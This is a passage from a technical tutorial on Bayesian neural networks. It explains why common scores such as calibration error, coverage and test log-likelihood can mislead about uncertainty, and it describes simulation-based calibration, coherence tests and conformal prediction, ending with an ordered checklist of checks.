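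The prior on the weights and the prior on the function can be quite different even for a single linear unit, whose slope is the product $w_1w_2$ of two weights. If both weights have a standard Gaussian prior, the slope has a standard deviation of 1 but is not Gaussian. It lies within 0.1 of zero with probability 22 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for a standard Gaussian slope, and more than 3 from zero with probability 2 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent. The prior on the function favours small effects with occasional large ones, which many modellers would choose deliberately.

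Sommer and Rügamer defend the default Gaussian prior on similar grounds. They cite work by Kobialka and colleagues as evidence that the prior may usefully regularise overparametrised networks, which have many spare weights. They also note that several recent samplers reached state-of-the-art results with this prior.

Wilson's argument and these results are good reasons to expect sensible predictions from a Gaussian prior. But the ResNet-20 that put nearly every photograph into the same few classes shows that this prior doesn't describe anyone's beliefs. The case for the prior and the objection to it also concern different parts of the forecast. Near the training data, the likelihood corrects much of what is odd about the prior. Far from the data, or along directions in which the training inputs don't vary, the prior alone determines the width of the function band, so good test scores on familiar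 data are no evidence that the width is right. Wilson also replies that the alternative, a single trained network, leaves out this uncertainty altogether.

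## Which tests of the predictions show whether the uncertainty can be trusted?

Researchers usually judge a Bayesian neural network by scoring its predictions on held-out data. Calibration error, coverage and log predictive density each detect some faults in those predictions. But a network can score well on all of them even if its uncertainty band for the true function is wrong or its draws miss much of the posterior. Finding those errors normally requires simulated data, for which the tester knows the true function.

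### Calibration error

With more than two classes, the expected calibration error (ECE) usually compares only the probability of the top class with how often that class is right. A classifier that gives a probability of 0.1 to each of ten equally common classes is right 10 per cent of the time, so its ECE is zero, like that of the constant 0.5 forecast in the first section. But its log predictive density is much worse, at $\ln 0.1 = -2.30$, than the roughly $-0.33$ of the image classifier that Izmailov and colleagues sampled with HMC.

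Errors can also cancel within a bin. Suppose a network gives its top class a probability of 0.8 on 100 ordinary photographs and on 100 blurred ones. It is right on 95 of the ordinary photographs and 65 of the blurred ones. Its overall accuracy is 160 out of 200, or 0.8, so the bin appears perfectly calibrated. But the network is underconfident on the ordinary photographs and overconfident on the blurred ones, where a user most needs a warning. Computing the ECE separately for each group gives 0.15 for both.

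Even a perfectly calibrated model has a measured ECE above zero, because ECE adds up absolute gaps and chance always produces some gaps. In a bin with 100 cases and a true frequency of 0.8, the measured frequency is off by about 0.03 on average. Two methods whose ECEs differ by 0.01 on a thousand test cases may well be equally calibrated.

### Coverage

When the coverage of a 90% band is measured on 100 independent test points, its standard error is $\sqrt{0.9\times0.1/100}$, or 3 percentage points. Any result between 84% and 96% is compatible with a correct band, and distinguishing 88% from 90% takes about 900 points. If the points are not independent, the error can be larger, and ten scans from each of ten patients may give little more information than ten independent points.

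Averaging coverage over all inputs can hide more serious errors. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 for half of the inputs and 0.3 for the other half, and a network draws a band of $\pm 0.38$ around the correct mean everywhere. The band contains practically every observation in the quiet half and 80 per cent in the noisy half. Average coverage therefore matches the stated 90 per cent, although the band is too wide in the quiet half and too narrow in the noisy half. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) therefore calls the usual coverage test a test of marginal predictive coverage, which does not establish coverage at a fixed input or show that the model is correct.

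Checking coverage separately in each region of the test set helps if there is enough data. With 100 test points split evenly among ten regions, each region's coverage has a standard error of 9.5 percentage points, so only large errors are detectable.

A better test is possible when the tester chooses the true function and the noise level. *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?* (2021) proposes simulating many data sets from that function and noise level, fitting the method to each, and recording how often the band contains its target at every test input. It evaluates function bands and predictive bands separately, at several levels such as 95, 90, 80 and 70 per cent. The summary score is the average squared difference between the coverage at each input and the stated level. The constant band above is off by 10 points at every input, so it scores 0.01, about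 ten times the score expected from chance alone with 100 simulations.

Even an exact posterior can have poor coverage on a function that the tester picked. In the earlier example with one unknown number, the exact 90% band contained a true value of 3 only a quarter of the time. Poor coverage on such a function could therefore come from the sampler or the prior.

### Log-likelihood can reward the wrong posterior

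Log predictive density is the hardest of the common scores to do well on with poor uncertainty estimates, and many papers treat a higher value as a sign that a method is closer to the posterior. In *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019) tested that assumption on problems small enough for HMC to serve as the reference. They compared HMC with ten other methods: six that fit an approximate distribution to the weights, the small-batch samplers SGLD and SGHMC, Monte Carlo dropout, and ensembles.

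The researchers used four synthetic data sets, two for regression and two for classification. In each pair, the network's prior suited one data set and was too flexible for the other. The regression networks had one hidden layer of 50 ReLU units. Every method used the same standard Gaussian prior on the weights and the true noise level.

- *Cubic.* The true function is $0.1x^3$ and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The 80 training inputs lie between 1 and 4 on either side of zero, with a gap in the middle. The true function is almost flat in the gap, and the prior allows far more variation than that.
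- *Wave.* The true function is $-(1+x)\sin(1.2x)$ and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. Only two training points lie in the middle third of the range, and the function moves about as much there as the prior expects.

The table gives results for HMC and five of the methods. Probabilistic backpropagation treats the weights as independent Gaussians and updates them one data point at a time. Width is the average width of the 95% predictive band.

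| Method | Cubic: log-likelihood | Cubic: width | Wave: error | Wave: log-likelihood | Wave: coverage | Wave: width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | −0.42 | 3.09 | 0.85 | −1.40 | 86% | 1.79 |
| SGHMC | −0.53 | 3.71 | 1.18 | −1.27 | 86% | 2.62 |
| SGLD | −0.28 | 2.06 | 0.86 | −3.60 | 75% | 1.37 |
| Ensemble | −0.27 | 2.12 | 0.90 | −6.65 | 84% | 1.50 |
| Dropout | −0.33 | 2.12 | 1.45 | −5.99 | 60% | 1.64 |
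| Probabilistic backpropagation | −0.25 | 2.01 | 2.92 | −106.78 | 32% | 0.81 |

On the cubic data, probabilistic backpropagation had the best log-likelihood and the lowest error of all the methods, including HMC, even though it had almost no function uncertainty. Its 95% bands were 2.01 wide, and noise alone would make them 1.96 wide. On the wave data, its bands were also barely wider than noise alone would make them (0.81 against 0.78), but it came last on error, log-likelihood and coverage. The results differed because the true function happened to stay near the prediction in the gap on the cubic data but not on the wave data.

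Coverage did not distinguish the methods on the cubic data, because it was 100 per cent for all of them. The test outputs evidently contained little or no noise, since the errors were between 0.12 and 0.29 and the noise would have added 0.5. Bands wide enough for noisy observations contain nearly all outputs with so little noise. Noisy test outputs would also have reduced HMC's disadvantage in log-likelihood.

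A calculation shows how easily the correct forecast can lose. Take an input in a gap where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the exact posterior predictive has a standard deviation of 1. An overconfident method predicts the same mean but includes only the noise. If the test value is the true function, at a distance $d$ from the mean, the correct forecast's advantage in log density is

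$$1.5\,d^2 - \ln 2,$$

which is negative when $d$ is below 0.68. If true functions follow the posterior, that happens 57 per cent of the time. The correct forecast has the higher score on average, by 0.43, because it wins by a lot when it wins. But most individual functions favour the overconfident method. More test points in the gap do not change this, because they all come from the same function.

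The scores were more useful on the wave data, where HMC had the lowest error and nearly the highest log-likelihood. They still ranked some methods oddly. SGHMC had a slightly better log-likelihood than HMC and the same coverage, although its bands were 46 per cent wider and its error was larger. In the easier classification problem, every method had perfect accuracy and a log-likelihood between $-0.03$ and 0, but nearly all gave less uncertainty than HMC. Yao and colleagues judged SGHMC the closest to HMC overall and found that SGLD drastically underestimated the uncertainty.

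The HMC reference chains were checked with plots of individual weights, which cannot reveal a missed mode. The reference is probably still good enough here, because HMC on a similar network of 50 units agreed closely with a Gaussian process in the study by Foong and colleagues.

*Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (2022) gives further examples in which the approximation with the higher log-likelihood is further from the posterior, including some where the model is right or nearly so. It also gives examples where the method with the higher log-likelihood has a larger prediction error. If the test data resemble the cases that matter, it is still sensible to choose the forecasting method with the best log-likelihood, even if it approximates the posterior poorly. But log-likelihood measures only the quality of the predictions, so the function band has to be tested separately.

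### Simulation-based calibration, step by step

Simulation-based calibration separates the sampler's errors from the model's. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, argue that recovering one chosen true value proves little. A correct posterior sometimes misses the value, and a faulty program with a far too wide posterior will usually include it. Their solution is to draw many true values from the prior. For a neural network the procedure is as follows:

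1. Draw weights $\tilde\theta$ from the prior and compute the function value $f_{\tilde\theta}(x)$ at an input of interest. This is the truth for this repetition.
2. Simulate an output at every training input, with the noise that the likelihood describes.
3. Run the sampler on the simulated data and keep $L$ nearly independent draws $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_L$.
4. Compute the rank of the truth, which is the number of sampled function values below it:
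$$r = \sum_{l=1}^{L}\mathbb{1}\{f_{\theta_l}(x) < f_{\tilde\theta}(x)\}.$$
5. Repeat $N$ times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the sampler is exact, then for any simulated data set the true value and the $L$ draws are $L+1$ independent draws from the same posterior. The true value is equally likely to be in any position among them, so its rank is uniform from 0 to $L$.

Bands that are too narrow push the ranks towards both ends of the histogram, bands that are too wide produce a hump in the middle, and draws that are systematically too low push the ranks towards the high end. Correlated draws can also cause spikes at both ends, even when the sampler is correct, so the chain needs thinning before the ranks are computed.

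Talts and colleagues recommend about 20 repetitions per bar of the histogram, so ten bars take 200 sampling runs, which is enough to detect only large errors. If the sampled functions have 80 per cent of the correct spread, each end bar should hold about 31 ranks instead of 20. Chance variation is about 4, so the error would probably show. With 95 per cent of the correct spread, each end bar should hold about 22, which is too close to 20 to distinguish from a correct sampler's result.

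A chain for the image classifier of Izmailov and colleagues took about twelve days on 512 processors, so 200 runs would take more than six years. The procedure is feasible for networks of around a thousand weights. Wizgall and colleagues did something close to it when they sampled 1,040 such problems for their benchmark, but they reported coverage instead of ranks.

The theorem holds for any single number computed from the weights, including each individual weight, but ranking weights gives misleading failures. In the one-unit network $v\tanh(ux)$, a chain that stays in the first sign-flipped copy it reaches is in the wrong copy half of the time, and the true $u$ then lies above or below all the draws. About a quarter of the ranks are 0 and a quarter are $L$, which looks like a serious failure even if the sampled functions are perfect. Ranking function values avoids this problem because both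 copies give the same function.

A sampler that ignores the data and returns draws from the prior would still pass a test that ranks function values, just as it would pass the coverage check in the benchmark of Wizgall and colleagues. One remedy is to rank the likelihood of the simulated training data in the same way. A correct sampler would still give uniform ranks, because the argument for uniformity holds for each data set separately. Weights drawn from the prior would nearly always fit the data worse than the true weights, so the true weights' ranks would cluster at the top.

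Talts and colleagues stress that simulation-based calibration checks only the computation. It doesn't show that the model can represent the real function, or that the posterior for one particular data set contains the truth.

### Does the network update like a Bayesian model?

Another group of tests needs no known truth. They check whether a method changes its forecasts in the way Bayes' rule requires. Pituk, Shirvaikar and Rainforth (2025), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave Like Bayesian Models?*, applied three of them to synthetic regression and image classification:

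- *Consistent updating.* The posterior after two batches of data should be the same whether the method learns from both at once or from one after the other.
- *Memory.* Learning from new data one batch at a time should not erase what the method learned from earlier data. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) proves this for exact Bayesian updating under certain assumptions, and notes that approximate methods have no such guarantee.
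- *Predictive coherence.* The current forecast should equal the average of the forecasts that the method expects to make after seeing one more observation $z$:

$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal{D}) = \int p(y\mid x,\mathcal{D},z)\;p(z\mid\mathcal{D})\,dz.$$

To test coherence, we draw an imaginary $z$ from the network's own forecast, update the network on it, and repeat this many times. The imaginary data contain no new information, so the updated distributions should average out to the original one. For example, suppose an unknown number has variance 1 and we measure it with noise variance 1. The exact posterior after one measurement has variance 0.5, and its mean varies across the imaginary data with variance 0.5, so the total is still 1. A method that gave the same means but an overconfident posterior variance of 0.25 would have a total of 0.75.

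*Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave Like Bayesian Models?* tested variational inference, the Laplace approximation, SGLD and SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that ordinary training passes through. All four failed to behave like Bayesian models. These widely used methods lost information from earlier data, updated their predictions inconsistently, and changed them as if new data had arrived when none had.

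SGLD is the only MCMC method that Pituk and colleagues list among the failures, which fits its known bias. They do not list HMC, and an exact posterior satisfies all three conditions, so the SGLD result is not evidence against full-data sampling.

A follow-up paper, *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026), measures the size of the failures with an incoherence ratio. This is the squared distance between the current forecast and the average updated forecast, divided by the typical squared distance of a single updated forecast from that average. Exact methods had ratios indistinguishable from zero on eight tabular data sets. BART, a Bayesian model made of regression trees, had a median ratio of 0.71, which Reason and colleagues attribute to an MCMC sampler that mixes poorly within a run. Laplace approximations were nearly coherent on these data, although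 Pituk and colleagues had listed the method as failing on different problems. Reason and colleagues warn that the ratio can only rank methods within one problem.

They also found that more accurate models are not always more coherent. TabPFN, a network pretrained to predict on small tables, had the best log-likelihood on seven of the eight data sets. On every classification set, its incoherence ratio was at least ten times that of the full Laplace approximation, which was generally less accurate. Coherence matters most when a network chooses its own training data, because it then has to predict how its forecasts will change. For a coherent model, two standard formulas for the value of a new observation agree. Across eight approximate models, the formulas led to different choices of data in 26 to 80 per cent of decisions. The harm from a wrong choice depended mainly on the model's accuracy.

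For a sampled network, coherence is weak evidence that the chain found the whole posterior. A chain confined to one region samples the exact posterior for a prior limited to that region, which is a coherent model, so the chain passes the test if every rerun ends in the same region. The test is informative only if the sampler is rerun from scratch, because reweighting the stored draws by the probability each gave to $z$ makes the equation above hold for any set of draws, good or bad.

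### Recalibration and conformal prediction

If a test shows that forecasts are miscalibrated, they can be corrected without sampling again. Temperature scaling multiplies a classifier's log-probabilities by one number, chosen on held-out data, and rescales the resulting probabilities to add up to 1. Unlike the posterior temperature, it changes only the finished forecast, not the sampled weights. The equivalent in regression is to find the stated level that gives the desired coverage on held-out data. If the 97% band contains 90% of the held-out observations, it becomes the new 90% band.

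These methods correct the average error on data like the held-out set. They don't help with the ordinary and blurred photographs above, because the overall frequency there is already right.

Conformal prediction comes with a guarantee for finite samples. The usual version needs a calibration set of $n$ observations that played no part in training, and works like this:

1. For each calibration point, compute the score $s_i = |y_i - \hat y(x_i)|/\hat s(x_i)$, where $\hat y$ is the network's mean forecast and $\hat s$ its predictive standard deviation.
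2. Sort the scores and let $q$ be the one in position $0.9\,(n+1)$, rounded up.
3. Use the band $\hat y(x)\pm q\,\hat s(x)$ for new inputs.

With 99 calibration points, $q$ is the 90th smallest score. If the new observation comes from the same source as the calibration points, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions among theirs, and the band contains the observation in 90 of those positions. Simulation-based calibration uses the same ranking argument for functions instead of observations. The argument holds however bad the network is, and whether or not its chains converged.

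The guarantee is an average over calibration sets and over inputs. Across sets of 99 calibration points, the true coverage varies around 90 per cent with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If $\hat s$ is the same for every input, the method can produce the constant band of $\pm 0.38$ that was wrong in both halves. The guarantee also assumes that the calibration and test data come from the same source, which is false when the test images are corrupted or come from a new hospital.

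Conformal prediction also doesn't give a band for the function, because its scores measure distances to noisy observations. In the worked example from the first section, the function band $m\pm0.06$ misses the true function $m+0.1$. With plenty of calibration data, conformal prediction has the same effect there as a learned noise level, widening the 95% predictive band to $\pm0.44$ and leaving the function band unchanged.

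Averaging 100 measurements at each calibration input gives values much closer to the function, because the noise falls from 0.2 to 0.02. The 95% conformal band for such averages is about $m\pm0.13$, which contains the true value. In many applications, however, nobody can repeat a measurement at the same input.

Another route is to calibrate on simulated data, where the true parameters are known. *CP4SBI* (2025) does this for credible sets of a simulator's parameters, using conformal calibration. It reports average coverage over 2,000 simulations separately from coverage for individual data sets, because coverage can be right on average but wrong for a particular data set. The same approach could be applied to a Bayesian network's functions by drawing true functions from the prior. The resulting function band would have the right coverage on average over that prior, so it could correct a sampler's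 errors but not a wrong prior.

### A practical order of checks

The tests below start with quick checks and cover the sampler before the model, because a poor held-out score is hard to interpret when the sampler may not be working correctly.

1. **Decide which band the application needs.** Someone who only wants to predict single noisy observations can go straight to the held-out data in step 5. Anyone who will use the function itself, or average many measurements, needs steps 2 to 4.
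2. **Plot functions drawn from the prior.** This takes seconds and needs no sampling. If the functions are much smoother than anything plausible, the bands will probably be too narrow.
3. **Compare several chains on function values.** Start them from separately trained networks and compute R-hat for $f_\theta(x)$ without noise, at inputs near the training data and far from them.
4. **Run the sampler on simulated data.** Use the real training inputs. A single simulated data set can already expose gross failures, and 200 allow a rough rank histogram. If the full network takes too long, a smaller version is better than nothing, though its posterior may be easier to sample. Then simulate from a function that the prior considers unlikely, such as one with a sharp bump, to see how far coverage falls.
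5. **Score the held-out data.** Compare the log predictive density with that of a single trained network and a deep ensemble, and report coverage by region with standard errors. If step 4 went well and these scores are poor, the prior or the noise model is the likelier culprit. Include some inputs from outside the training range if the network will meet them in use.
6. **Test coherence if the network will choose its own data.** Rerun the sampler for each imaginary observation.
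7. **Recalibrate last, on fresh data.** A conformal band has roughly the right average coverage even when the sampler has failed, so recalibrating earlier would hide the problems that the other steps can find.
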